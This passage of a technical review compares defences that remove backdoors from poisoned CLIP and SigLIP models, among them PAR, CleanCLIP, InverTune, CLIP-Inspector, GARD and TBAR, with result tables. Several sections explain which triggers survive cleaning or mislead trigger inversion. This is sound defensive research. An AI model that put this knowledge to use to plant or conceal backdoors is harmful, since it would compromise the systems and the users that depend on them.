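| BadNet (noise) | 59.6 / 89.9 | 55.1 / 6.4 | 55.5 / 0.1 |
| BadNet-Stripes | 59.8 / 99.1 | 54.7 / 86.8 | 54.4 / 50.1 |
| Blended (noise) | 58.6 / 50.9 | 55.0 / 0.1 | 55.5 / 0.0 |
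| Blended-Stripes | 59.7 / 99.8 | 55.0 / 15.2 | 54.6 / 0.1 |
| Blended-Triangles | 58.9 / 99.7 | 54.6 / 91.4 | 54.9 / 15.9 |
| Blended-Text | 59.3 / 99.8 | 54.7 / 62.9 | 56.1 / 37.3 |
| BadCLIP | 59.9 / 95.0 | 55.2 / 19.6 | 54.7 / 18.2 |

PAR left a lower attack success rate than CleanCLIP in every row except WaNet, where both reached zero. Accuracy was about the same for the two methods. PAR's advantage was largest for overlays. With PAR, the success rate of Blended-Stripes fell from above 95% to 0.1% in both models.

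At the default threshold, though, the small striped patch used in BadNet-Stripes still fooled the ResNet-50 model on 42.4% of images and the ViT-B/32 model on 50.1%. These rates are too high to call either model clean. The text watermark also fooled the ViT-B/32 model on more than a third of images.

Some differences between the methods are too small to mean much. Over three runs of PAR on ResNet-50, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 6.1 points for BadNet-Stripes and 3.1 for BadCLIP. Singh and colleagues call this variation marginal, but it is larger than the differences between the methods for BadCLIP on ViT-B/32 (1.4 points) and for BadNet-Stripes with "refrigerator" as the target (3.3 points, with PAR at 34.4% and CleanCLIP at 37.7%).

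The CleanCLIP baseline also depends heavily on tuning. When Liang and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to their own BadCLIP model, the attack success rate was 89.6% and accuracy was 54.0%. With Singh and colleagues' settings, CleanCLIP reduced the success rate of the same attack to 40.1% at nearly the same accuracy. The comparison does not include CleanerCLIP, whose code was not available, so it is unclear how it would handle stripe triggers.

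### Why RoCLIP is an awkward baseline

RoCLIP was designed in 2023 for pretraining a CLIP model on poisoned data, which is a different task from repairing a finished model with trusted data. At regular intervals, it matches altered images to captions from a constantly changing pool, so that a poisoned image is not always paired with its false caption.

To adapt RoCLIP for repair, Singh and colleagues started from OpenAI's pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it with the method for 24 epochs on the 400,000 pairs that included the 2,000 poisoned ones. RoCLIP thus had more data than CleanCLIP and PAR, which used only clean pairs, but its data still contained the trigger. Accuracy was about 10 points lower than in the poisoned models. A higher learning rate lowered it further, to 40.7%, and BadNet-Stripes still worked 45% of the time. These results are a good reason not to use RoCLIP as a repair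 method, but they don't show that it fails at its intended purpose.

RoCLIP also uses AutoAugment, but its attack success rate was 75.1% for the noise patch and only 7.0% for Blended-Stripes. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that AutoAugment helps against noise but not against stripes, although RoCLIP's training set-up was too different from CleanCLIP's to settle the question.

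### Which part of PAR does the work?

The learning-rate schedule accounts for some of PAR's advantage. Singh and colleagues also ran PAR with CleanCLIP's ordinary cosine schedule and a peak learning rate of 2e-5:

| Trigger | CleanCLIP | PAR, CleanCLIP's schedule | PAR, own schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet-Stripes | 53.0 / 62.3 | 53.1 / 51.5 | 53.0 / 42.4 |
| Blended-Stripes | 53.1 / 61.8 | 55.1 / 25.4 | 53.5 / 0.1 |

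They conclude that the schedule has little effect, but the Blended-Stripes backdoor worked on a quarter of images after cleaning with the ordinary schedule and almost never with PAR's. Part of that gap may reflect gentler cleaning, since accuracy was 1.6 points higher with the ordinary schedule. For BadNet-Stripes, the schedule accounts for roughly half of PAR's 20-point advantage.

The added noise matters as well. With only the blanked-out squares, Blended-Stripes still had an 18.7% success rate. With only Gaussian noise, the rate was 0.2%, though accuracy fell to 50.9%. Using both, which is the default, gave a 0.1% success rate and 53.5% accuracy. Noise looks nothing like stripes, so an augmentation apparently does not have to resemble a trigger to be useful against it.

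PAR trains on noisy images and CleanCLIP does not, which may explain some of PAR's lead on the noise triggers. This also complicates the claim that PAR has no bias towards particular triggers. No reported run keeps PAR's schedule and augmentations but switches off the perturbation term, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from pushing the embeddings away, the method's main idea.

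### Poisoning rates and other models

The default poisoning rate of 0.5% is a hard test for cleaning methods. BadNet-Stripes already had a 92% success rate at 0.05%, or 200 pairs. At 0.25%, the success rate was 40% after CleanCLIP and 19% after PAR, compared with 62.3% and 42.4% at the default rate. As in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, adding poisoned pairs had little effect on the success rate before cleaning but a large effect afterwards. PAR did better than CleanCLIP at all four rates tested.

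Singh and colleagues also tried two models with higher accuracy. They poisoned the first, a CLIP model with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder and an image resolution of 336 × 336, for eight epochs at a rate of 1%. The second is a SigLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Model and trigger | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, BadNet-Stripes | 73.5 / 100.0 | 68.7 / 84.5 | 65.8 / 0.0 |
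| ViT-L/14, Blended-Text | 73.7 / 99.3 | 68.9 / 83.4 | 65.2 / 17.0 |
| SigLIP, BadNet-Stripes | 74.8 / 99.8 | 70.2 / 56.8 | 70.1 / 36.6 |
| SigLIP, Blended-Text | 74.7 / 99.4 | 68.4 / 87.6 | 69.3 / 30.9 |

On ViT-L/14, PAR completely removed the striped-patch backdoor, which it had removed less effectively on the smaller models. But accuracy fell by about 8 points, which is more than the "marginal degradation" the paper describes and more than the 5 points lost with CleanCLIP. The same threshold seems to have cleaned this model more aggressively, so part of PAR's advantage probably comes from changing the model more.

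SigLIP's loss is on a different scale, so they raised the threshold to 3.4, without searching for the best value. That threshold requires a mean cosine of −0.7 between the new and old embeddings, so the two point in largely opposite directions. This is closer to the sign reversal that would leave a backdoor intact, and about a third of triggered images still fooled the model.

All these models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues also ran one small test of PAR on a model poisoned from the start, which they trained on a million CC3M pairs with the Blended noise trigger. PAR reduced its attack success rate from 91.3% to 0.0%, and accuracy rose from 5.9% to 6.1%. This is encouraging, but the model was barely usable, and PAR also easily removes this trigger from models backdoored by fine-tuning.

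### Caption retrieval

A model can look nearly repaired in a classification test and still have a working backdoor in search. On 5,000 MSCOCO images with the trigger, Singh and colleagues found the target among the top five captions at these rates after cleaning, in percent:

| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (noise) | 19.4 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
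| BadNet-Stripes | 52.1 | 20.9 | 84.7 | 51.6 |
| Blended (noise) | 44.3 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Blended-Stripes | 76.0 | 5.0 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Blended-Triangles | 71.6 | 24.1 | 98.5 | 91.5 |
| Blended-Text | 32.5 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 45.4 |
| BadCLIP | 62.6 | 31.2 | 28.5 | 27.1 |

PAR again did better throughout, and retrieval on clean images was similar for the two methods, at roughly 70%. PAR failed only against Blended-Triangles on ViT-B/32. It had reduced that attack's success rate to 15.9% on ImageNet, but in retrieval the target was still among the top five captions for 91.5% of triggered images. A top-five measure is easier for an attack to meet than a top-one measure, but Blended-Stripes was measured the same way and its rate was 1.7%.

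For SigLIP, PAR's retrieval results were worse than its classification results suggest. With BadNet-Stripes, the target still appeared for 60.1% of triggered images after PAR, almost as often as after CleanCLIP (61.8%). PAR also lowered retrieval on clean images from 85.0% to 74.4%, while CleanCLIP lowered it only to 80.4%.

A stricter test is whether the model still retrieves a correct caption for a triggered image. In the ResNet-50 model with Blended-Stripes, PAR reduced the attack success rate on ImageNet to 0.1%, but the model ranked a correct caption first for only 27.9% of triggered images, compared with 44.0% of clean ones. The stripes may cause some of that gap by obscuring the picture, but how much is unknown without the same measurement on a model that never had a backdoor. After CleanCLIP, the figure for triggered images was 8.6%, so PAR restored much more of the encoder's ability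 to recognize the content of a triggered image.

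## Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it

CleanCLIP and PAR never show the model a triggered image, so they can only remove a backdoor as a side effect of other changes. Trigger inversion supplies the missing images. The defender searches for a pattern that has the same effect as the unknown trigger, adds it to trusted images, and trains the model to treat those images as if the pattern were not there. The search is much easier if the defender first works out which label the attacker chose.

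Most of these methods exploit neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, calculated from the model's own gradients, that make the model misclassify it. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that does this to most images. Clean models are vulnerable to both, but poisoning also makes it easy to change a model's prediction for any image to one particular label. A search for a universal perturbation in a backdoored model therefore often finds a pattern that produces that label.

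### Two forerunners from 2024

Kuang and colleagues' Adversarial Backdoor Defense uses adversarial examples as substitutes for triggered images. Sun, Li and colleagues write in *InverTune* that this defence optimises a universal perturbation and then trains the model to unlearn the perturbation's effect. They call the defence's performance far from satisfactory but leave it out of their comparison of methods.

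Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Threats*, need no substitute because they assume that the defender runs a training platform and can inspect the poisoned data. Their method, local token unlearning, has four steps:

1. A clean CLIP model scores every training pair, and the pairs whose image and caption match poorly become the suspicious set.
2. The defender trains the poisoned model to match the suspicious images to their captions even more closely, which exaggerates the backdoor. (The printed formula would do the opposite, so it probably contains a sign error.)
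3. The pairs that the overfitted model matches most closely are the likeliest to be poisoned.
4. The defender trains the poisoned model to pull those images and captions apart.

The "token" part limits the forgetting to selected pieces of each caption, based on how much each piece contributes to the caption's match with the image. *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024), which seems to be a longer account of the method, also describes pairing the suspicious images with one another's captions to get more training examples.

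On a ViT-B/32 model with 1,500 poisoned pairs in 500,000, unlearning left attack success rates between 0% and 2.8% for BadNet, Blended, SIG and SSBA. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points. CleanCLIP lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points and left SIG with a 48% success rate. Restricting the forgetting to selected tokens made little difference, since three of the four rates were already below 0.3% without it.

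These numbers measure how well unlearning can work with real triggered images, which someone who only downloaded the model does not have. The method also starts from mismatched captions, so it would probably miss a label-consistent attack, which Liang and colleagues did not test.

### How InverTune finds the target label

Sun and colleagues presented InverTune at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. To use it, the defender needs the model's weights and some trusted images, but no poisoned data.

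The defender first optimises a universal perturbation that moves images away from their own class and towards whichever wrong class is closest. Nothing in this objective refers to a particular target. The model then classifies the same images with and without the perturbation, and the estimated target is the class whose share of the predictions grows most:

$$
\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\left(P_{\text{perturbed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\right)
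$$

In a BadCLIP model with "mushroom" as the target, the perturbation increased the number of images classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The next largest increase was 2 percentage points, for agaric, a kind of mushroom.

The estimate was correct for all six attacks tested, but not always by a wide margin. For BadNet, mushroom gained 40 points and echidna gained 23. For WaNet, mushroom led agaric by fewer than 200 images. The sixth attack, BadEncoder, tampers with the image encoder instead of poisoning image-caption pairs. Mushroom gained only 4.2 points under this attack, but no other class gained more than 0.6.

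Sun and colleagues also present a theorem that the universal perturbation is functionally equivalent to the trigger. The proof assumes that moving towards the target's caption is the most efficient way to change any image's classification, which is most of the conclusion. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments. EftCLIP, a 2025 method, also locates the affected labels before fine-tuning.

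### From a label to a trigger

Once the defender has a target label, the next step is to search for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel of an image $x$:

$$
\tilde x = m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x
$$

The search minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- Alignment (weight 5): the altered image should match the target's caption better than any other class caption.
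- Embedding (weight 0.5): its embedding should stay close to that of the original image.
- Visual similarity (weight 1): it should look like the original.
- Mask size (weight 0.01): the mask should be small.

The recovered patterns worked on 76% to 91% of images, 4 to 9 percentage points less often than the real triggers. A defender can measure this rate without knowing the real trigger, which helps in choosing the weights. When Sun and colleagues raised the weight on mask size from 0.01 to 0.1, the rate fell from 90% to 10% for Blended and from 76% to almost zero for SIG. Both triggers cover the whole image, and a strong preference for small masks rules out such patterns.

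### Tuning only the affected neurons

The repair uses one batch of 64 clean images and copies of them with the recovered pattern added. The defender compares the average activations (the outputs of the network's neurons) of the two sets in each layer, and selects layers where the relative difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In a ResNet-50, this selects the last of four stages. In a ViT-B/32, it selects the fourth and fifth of twelve blocks. A clustering algorithm then splits the neurons in those layers into two groups, and the defender trains only the group with the larger differences.

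Training lasts 200 steps and minimises

$$
L_{\text{tune}}=\sum_{i}\left(a_i(\tilde x)-a_i(x)\right)^2+\beta\left(s(x,y)-s_0(x,y)\right)^2
$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of a selected neuron, $s(x,y)$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its caption, and $s_0(x,y)$ is the same similarity in the model before tuning. The left-hand term makes the neurons respond to a triggered image as they do to the clean one. The right-hand term preserves the model's behaviour on clean images, which PAR deliberately disrupts.

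β is 0.5 by default. Setting it to zero reduced accuracy to 0.12%, presumably because neurons can then satisfy the left-hand term without responding to the image at all.

### Results and a less favourable retest

Sun and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet training images to find the target and the pattern, and gave each of the other methods 500,000 clean CC3M pairs. These are their results on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, which they had backdoored by fine-tuning (clean accuracy / attack success rate):

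| Attack | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 58.2 / 87.7 | 51.9 / 4.6 | 51.9 / 3.9 | 53.6 / 6.0 | 56.1 / 0.02 |
| Blended | 58.7 / 96.4 | 51.4 / 52.4 | 52.4 / 11.4 | 54.2 / 0.2 | 53.5 / 0.1 |
| SIG | 58.3 / 82.6 | 51.4 / 36.7 | 52.6 / 9.9 | 52.0 / 22.9 | 54.3 / 0.3 |
| WaNet | 58.6 / 96.2 | 51.5 / 25.0 | 51.6 / 10.9 | 53.9 / 4.5 | 54.8 / 0.1 |
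| BadEncoder | 53.1 / 80.1 | 55.3 / 5.2 | 52.1 / 0.2 | 54.3 / 2.3 | 55.8 / 1.0 |
| BadCLIP | 58.3 / 98.4 | 54.2 / 75.2 | 51.7 / 21.2 | 51.0 / 17.8 | 55.3 / 0.5 |

(For SIG and BadEncoder, another table in the paper gives 0.03% and 0.02% after InverTune.)

InverTune left an attack success rate of about 1% or less in every row. In caption retrieval on MSCOCO, the target was among the top ten captions for at most 1.7% of triggered images. The abstract reports an average reduction of 97.87% in attack success for a 3.07% loss of accuracy, but these figures match only the BadCLIP row. Also against BadCLIP, the accuracy loss was greater on other encoders, at 7 points for ViT-B/16 and 6 for ViT-B/32.

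Low learning rates probably make the other methods look worse here than they should. Sun and colleagues ran PAR at about a sixth of the peak learning rate its developers used, and CleanerCLIP at about an eleventh. For BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, they report 76% attack success after PAR, while Singh and colleagues reported 18%.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the competing method GARD, retested InverTune on their own backdoored models. One attack defeated it, but the others succeeded only 0.1% to 9.9% of the time after cleaning. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. A rival team has less reason to tune InverTune carefully, so its true performance may lie between the two sets of results. In both sets, InverTune usually reduces the attack success rate to a few percent or less.

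The same retest contains the best evidence that inversion saves data. Wang and colleagues gave each method the same 20,000 ImageNet images, with class names as captions, and measured these attack success rates on ViT-B/32:

| Attack | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.0 | 7.9 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 33.4 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| SIG | 99.6 | 91.0 | 80.1 | 9.6 |
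| BadEncoder | 99.4 | 1.0 | 25.7 | 7.1 |
| BadCLIP | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 4.2 |
| BadVision | 99.6 | 80.8 | 77.7 | 52.2 |

CleanCLIP and PAR trained for the same number of epochs as with 500,000 pairs, so the smaller set also gave them far fewer training steps. Still, a defender with 20,000 images and an unknown patch trigger would do much better with InverTune. InverTune took 93 minutes in total on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 148 for PAR and 215 for CleanCLIP on their usual 500,000 pairs.

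### Repairing a prompt-tuned model with CLIP-Inspector

Some companies adapt CLIP to their own classes by prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders frozen and trains a small extra network that adjusts the class captions for each image. If a company outsources this work, the contractor can hide a backdoor in that network. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) detects such backdoors and then uses the trigger pattern it recovers for repair.

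CLIP-Inspector tries every class on a candidate list instead of estimating the target from one perturbation. For each class, it searches for a perturbation that makes the model assign 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled photographs to that class. The perturbation can change each colour value by at most 4/255, and the search lasts only 32 steps. The suspected target is the class for which the search succeeds most easily. To repair the model, the defender adds that class's perturbation to labelled images from the model's own task and fine-tunes the small network to give the correct labels.

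Jindal and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on clean images, on images with random noise, and on images with a pattern recovered for the wrong class. The table shows attack success rates averaged over ten datasets:

| Attack | Before | Clean images | Random noise | Wrong-class pattern | Recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (prompt attack) | 99.0 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 7.6 |
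| BadCLIP, adaptive | 64.1 | 59.4 | 55.1 | 43.5 | 4.2 |
| Blended | 99.7 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| SIBA | 66.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| WaNet | 92.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 70.0 | 5.3 |

(The BadCLIP in this table is a different attack from the one in the rest of the report. Bai and colleagues gave the same name to an attack that learns an invisible whole-image perturbation together with the prompt network. The adaptive version trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger. SIBA is a faint pattern on about 3% of the pixels.)

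The recovered pattern reduced every attack's success rate to below 8%. Accuracy stayed within 1 point of its starting value except for SIBA, where it rose by 2 points. The controls are more informative than a before-and-after comparison because they show that most of the benefit comes from having the right pattern. SIBA is the exception, since any fine-tuning removed most of that backdoor.

All of this concerns backdoors in a small add-on network. Jindal and colleagues also detected backdoors in three models with poisoned image encoders, but did not try to repair those models.

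### Does the pattern have to look like the trigger?

The recovered pattern apparently does not need to look like the trigger for the repair to work. CLIP-Inspector can only add faint noise to an image, yet its repair worked against WaNet, which warps the image. When Sun and colleagues inverted patch triggers, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner as the original, but for the other triggers they got irregular shapes that were just as useful for cleaning.

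The structural similarity score compares an altered image with its clean original, so it measures how visible a pattern is, not whether two patterns are alike. Jindal and colleagues point out that images with their recovered pattern score about 0.93, close to the 0.96 for images with the prompt attack's real trigger, but this closeness mostly reflects the limit of 4/255. Their patterns scored about 0.94 for all four standard attacks, even though the real triggers ranged from 0.51 (Blended) to almost 1 (SIBA).

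The recovered pattern does not have to work as well as the real trigger either. Sun and colleagues built an attack to resist inversion, and the pattern they recovered worked on only 64% of images, against 99% for the real trigger. Tuning on that pattern still reduced the attack success rate to 0.01%.

It may matter whether the optimised pattern is confined to a small area or spread over the whole image. Wang and colleagues optimised a 32 × 32 patch in the centre of the image to disturb the embeddings of a BadCLIP model, whose real trigger was a 16 × 16 patch in the corner. The attacker's target gained the most probability of all 1,000 classes. When they instead used a faint perturbation of the whole image, the target ranked 147th.

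The result was reversed for BadVision, an attack with an invisible trigger over the whole image. The target ranked first with a whole-image perturbation and 218th with a patch. A recovered pattern can thus expose the backdoor even if its size and position are wrong, but a defender who searches only for patches may miss a trigger that covers the image.

### When the pattern is an ordinary adversarial perturbation

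A pattern can send every image to the suspected target without using the backdoor. When Jindal and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for reconstructing triggers in ordinary classifiers, to a clean prompt-tuned model, it produced a pattern that worked on 99.6% of images, about the same as in the backdoored models. CLIP-Inspector's pattern worked on 7.5% of images in the clean model and on 73% to 99% in the backdoored ones. When the size of the change is strictly limited and the search is short, a working pattern is easy to find only in a model that already has a shortcut to the target.

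A model trained on an ordinary adversarial pattern learns to resist that pattern and may keep the backdoor. Sun and colleagues tested this by running InverTune's repair with the universal perturbation from its first step instead of the inverted trigger. The attack success rate was still 23% for BadNet, 54% for BadCLIP and 90% for Blended. Using adversarial examples aimed at the mushroom class reduced BadCLIP's rate to 33%, while using the inverted trigger reduced it to 0.5%. These results also contradict a literal reading of their theorem, because a perturbation equivalent to the trigger should have removed the backdoor equally well.

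InverTune concludes that trigger inversion is indispensable. That seems true of its light repair, which uses one fixed pattern, 64 images and a small group of neurons, but GARD is a counterexample to the general claim because it never estimates a target or a trigger. At each training step, GARD calculates new perturbations that move each image's embedding as far as possible, then trains the encoder to move the embeddings back. Wang and colleagues report that ten epochs of training on 20,000 images gave attack success rates below 1% for six attacks on two encoders.

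GARD needs both whole-image and patch perturbations to counter both BadCLIP and BadVision. Without the patches, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time, and without the whole-image perturbations, the BadVision attack succeeded 37% of the time. Continually updated adversarial patterns can apparently replace an inverted trigger if they include the kind of change the trigger makes to an image, though so far the only evidence comes from GARD's developers.

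On a clean model, a good inversion method should find nothing to unlearn. When Sun and colleagues ran InverTune on one, the estimated target was "wool" in one run and "desktop computer" in another, and the recovered patterns worked on less than 0.2% of images. Tuning on them anyway lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.7 points, much less than the drop PAR caused in an unpoisoned model.

A defender could therefore repeat the search and stop if the label keeps changing and the patterns fail. But a very weak backdoor can go unnoticed. When about 50 of 500,000 pairs were poisoned, BadCLIP succeeded only 1.3% of the time, and InverTune could not identify the attack's target.

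### When the estimated target is wrong

The dependence on a correct target label is InverTune's main weakness. Sun and colleagues deliberately gave it wrong labels for a BadCLIP model whose real target was "mushroom":

| Label used | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 55.3 | 0.5 |
| Agaric | 55.7 | 1.0 |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | 56.0 | 49.4 |
| Cardigan | 56.2 | 57.6 |
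| Bee | 56.5 | 78.9 |

The label "agaric" worked because it is nearly a synonym of the correct label. Repairs with the other labels left at least half of the backdoor in place but gave slightly higher accuracy than the repair with the correct label, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have preferred them.

Wang and colleagues showed that InverTune can choose the wrong target label on its own. They took a BadCLIP model with "banana" as the target and replaced its patch with an optimised trigger that covered the whole image. InverTune chose "screen", and the model classified 73% of the perturbed images as screens, so the estimate would have looked convincing. After the repair, the attack still worked 72.6% of the time. When they supplied the correct label and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 3.5%.

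The same thing happened with BadVision. InverTune chose "maraca" instead of "mushroom", and the attack success rate was still 56% after cleaning.

Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to InverTune's use of an adversarial patch, which detects triggers that cover the image poorly. This cannot fully explain the errors, because Blended, SIG and WaNet also alter the whole image, and InverTune identified their targets correctly in Sun and colleagues' tests. Both failures involve optimised triggers. BadVision also trains the encoder to distinguish its trigger from other adversarial noise, which seems well suited to defeating this kind of search. A cautious defender could identify the target twice, once with a patch and once with a faint whole-image perturbation, and invert a trigger for each label that stands out.

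### When there are several targets

An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and label. Sun and colleagues tested this with the BadCLIP attack, using mushroom and lemon as the target labels. Both ranked at the top in the identification step, and one round of tuning reduced their attack success rates to 0.6% and 2.2%. The pattern recovered for mushroom also put lemon among the top three classes for 78% of images, so the two backdoors seem to have shared part of their mechanism.

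With four targets, one round removed only the "ski" backdoor and left the other three at 21% to 23%. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, and accuracy fell from 58.4% before cleaning to 54.8%. A defender who doesn't know the number of backdoors would have to repeat the procedure until no label stands out. All four triggers came from the same attack method, which may be why they were easy to remove together. A model with a patch trigger for one label and a warp trigger for another would be a harder test.

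### What each method assumes

| Method | Data | Labels or captions | Candidate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local token unlearning | The poisoned training set and a clean CLIP model | Captions, including the false ones | None |
| InverTune | 50,000 trusted images, 64 of them for tuning | Class names | 1,000 ImageNet classes |
| CLIP-Inspector with repair | 1,000 unrelated images, plus a small set from the model's task | Labels for the repair only | 50 per dataset, or fewer |
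| GARD | 20,000 trusted images | Class names or captions | None |

A classifier with fixed classes has a complete list of candidate targets, but CLIP accepts any text, so an attacker could choose a brand, a person or a phrase that isn't on the list. Sun and colleagues argue that the 1,000 ImageNet classes are broad enough for some class to be close to almost any target, and cite the agaric result. That result shows that a near-synonym of the target is good enough, but it doesn't show that every target has one among those classes. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, the real target was always on the list.

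Adding more candidates helps only if the defender can guess what kind of target to include, and each candidate adds to CLIP-Inspector's running time. It scans 50 classes in just under an hour on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so 1,000 classes would take most of a day. InverTune needs only one universal perturbation regardless of the list's length, so a defender can add the names and phrases that matter most in their application with little extra computation.

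## Editing weights or prompts instead of retraining the encoder

InverTune uses a recovered trigger to retrain a small group of neurons. A defender can also use the trigger to find which weight change strengthens the backdoor, then apply the opposite change. TBAR (2025) does this with a single subtraction. TSC (2025) needs no trigger and blends the backdoored network with a rearranged copy of itself. Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT, 2025) leaves both encoders unchanged and adjusts only the class captions.

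### How TBAR subtracts a backdoor

A task vector is a network's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. Adding a task vector to a model's weights gives the model that skill, and subtracting the vector removes it.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, treat the backdoor as one of these skills. TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic) has four steps:

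1. Collect a "forget set" of triggered images, each with a caption that names the target.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on this set alone, which strengthens the backdoor.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the trigger vector.
4. Subtract a multiple of that vector from the backdoored model.

Writing $\theta_b$ for the backdoored weights and $\theta_{b+t}$ for the weights after the extra training, the calculation is

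$$
\hat\tau_t=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b
\qquad
\hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau_t
$$

The defender chooses the strength α by trying several values on a small validation set.

A model with two weights shows the arithmetic. Suppose it calls an image a banana when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive. Here $x_1$ measures how much the picture looks like a banana (1 for a banana, −1 for a clear dog, −0.5 for a blurry dog), and $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoored weights are (2, 3). Fine-tuning on triggered dogs with banana captions moves them to (1.9, 3.5), so the trigger vector is (−0.1, 0.5). The table gives the scores of triggered images after subtracting different multiples of it:

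| α | Weights | Clear dog | Blurry dog | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.0, 3.0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | (2.3, 1.5) | −0.8 | 0.35 | 3.8 |
| 6 | (2.6, 0.0) | −2.6 | −1.3 | 2.6 |
| 15 | (3.5, −4.5) | −8.0 | −6.25 | −1.0 |

At α = 3, the trigger no longer makes the model classify a clear photo of a dog as a banana, but it still works on a blurry one. At α = 6, the trigger has no effect. At α = 15, the association is reversed, and the trigger makes the model reject real bananas. The subtraction also changed the first weight, which is unrelated to the trigger. This is harmless here, but in a network with millions of weights, such side effects can lower accuracy.

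### Results with a known trigger

TBAR works best when the defender has real triggered images. A defender could have these if they fine-tuned a public model and later found the poisoned pairs in their own data.

Abdelraheem and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's models by fine-tuning them on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and gave TBAR a separate forget set of 1,500 triggered pairs. They also tested gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to do worse on the forget set. These are the results for ViT-L/14 (clean accuracy / attack success rate, in percent):

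| Attack | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | Gradient ascent | TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 74.9 / 99.9 | 69.0 / 1.4 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 74.2 / 0.1 |
| Blended | 74.8 / 99.9 | 69.3 / 0.3 | 73.4 / 0.0 | 74.3 / 0.2 |
| WaNet | 74.8 / 99.8 | 70.6 / 0.1 | 73.2 / 0.0 | 74.1 / 0.2 |
| BadCLIP | 74.8 / 100.0 | 70.6 / 73.6 | 73.2 / 0.0 | 72.7 / 0.1 |

TBAR removed all four backdoors and lowered accuracy by about 2 points for BadCLIP and less than 1 for the three standard attacks. On the smaller ViT-B/32, accuracy fell by about 1 to 2 points for the standard attacks and 5 for BadCLIP. Accuracy on other datasets also fell less than with CleanCLIP.

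The comparison with CleanCLIP is less impressive than it looks because Abdelraheem and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at ten times the learning rate that Bansal and colleagues used for OpenAI's model. On ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP lowered accuracy by about 10 points, twice as much as in Singh and colleagues' tests.

Gradient ascent did about as well as TBAR, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the real trigger. But TBAR is easier to stop at the right point. One or two epochs of gradient ascent were enough, and further training often sharply reduced accuracy. Extra epochs did little harm with TBAR, and in a separate test with WaNet, changing α by 10% made almost no difference.

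A larger forget set did not clearly improve the results. Adding clean images to the set made the results worse, presumably because the vector then also contained some of what the model needs for ordinary images.

### Results with an estimated trigger

If the trigger is unknown, TBAR can use a recovered one. Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, a 2023 detection method that searches for the smallest pattern that gives all images similar embeddings. They added this pattern to clean images, used the model's predicted class as the target, and wrote matching captions.

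The real trigger often kept weakening after the recovered pattern had stopped working, so they kept increasing α for about ten more steps, unless accuracy fell below a set limit.

| Attack | ViT-B/32, gradient ascent | ViT-B/32, TBAR | ViT-L/14, gradient ascent | ViT-L/14, TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 60.4 / 8.3 | 60.3 / 0.3 | 74.4 / 49.3 | 74.3 / 15.3 |
| Blended | 56.9 / 76.4 | 55.6 / 0.9 | 74.8 / 99.9 | 73.7 / 1.2 |
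| WaNet | 60.2 / 35.7 | 56.9 / 0.6 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 74.4 / 0.0 |

With an imperfect trigger, TBAR was much more reliable than gradient ascent. But it lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy by almost 6 points against the Blended attack, and on ViT-L/14 the BadNet trigger still worked on 15% of images. Abdelraheem and colleagues say TBAR matched the other methods' attack success rates on the larger model, but CleanCLIP had reduced BadNet's success rate to 1.4%. TBAR's 15% result came with an accuracy loss of less than 1 point, so a larger α might have removed more of the backdoor.

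There is no TBAR result for BadCLIP because DECREE does not detect it. This is a serious gap because BadCLIP is the attack CleanCLIP handles worst. InverTune can recover a working pattern for BadCLIP, so an obvious next experiment would be to use that pattern in TBAR.

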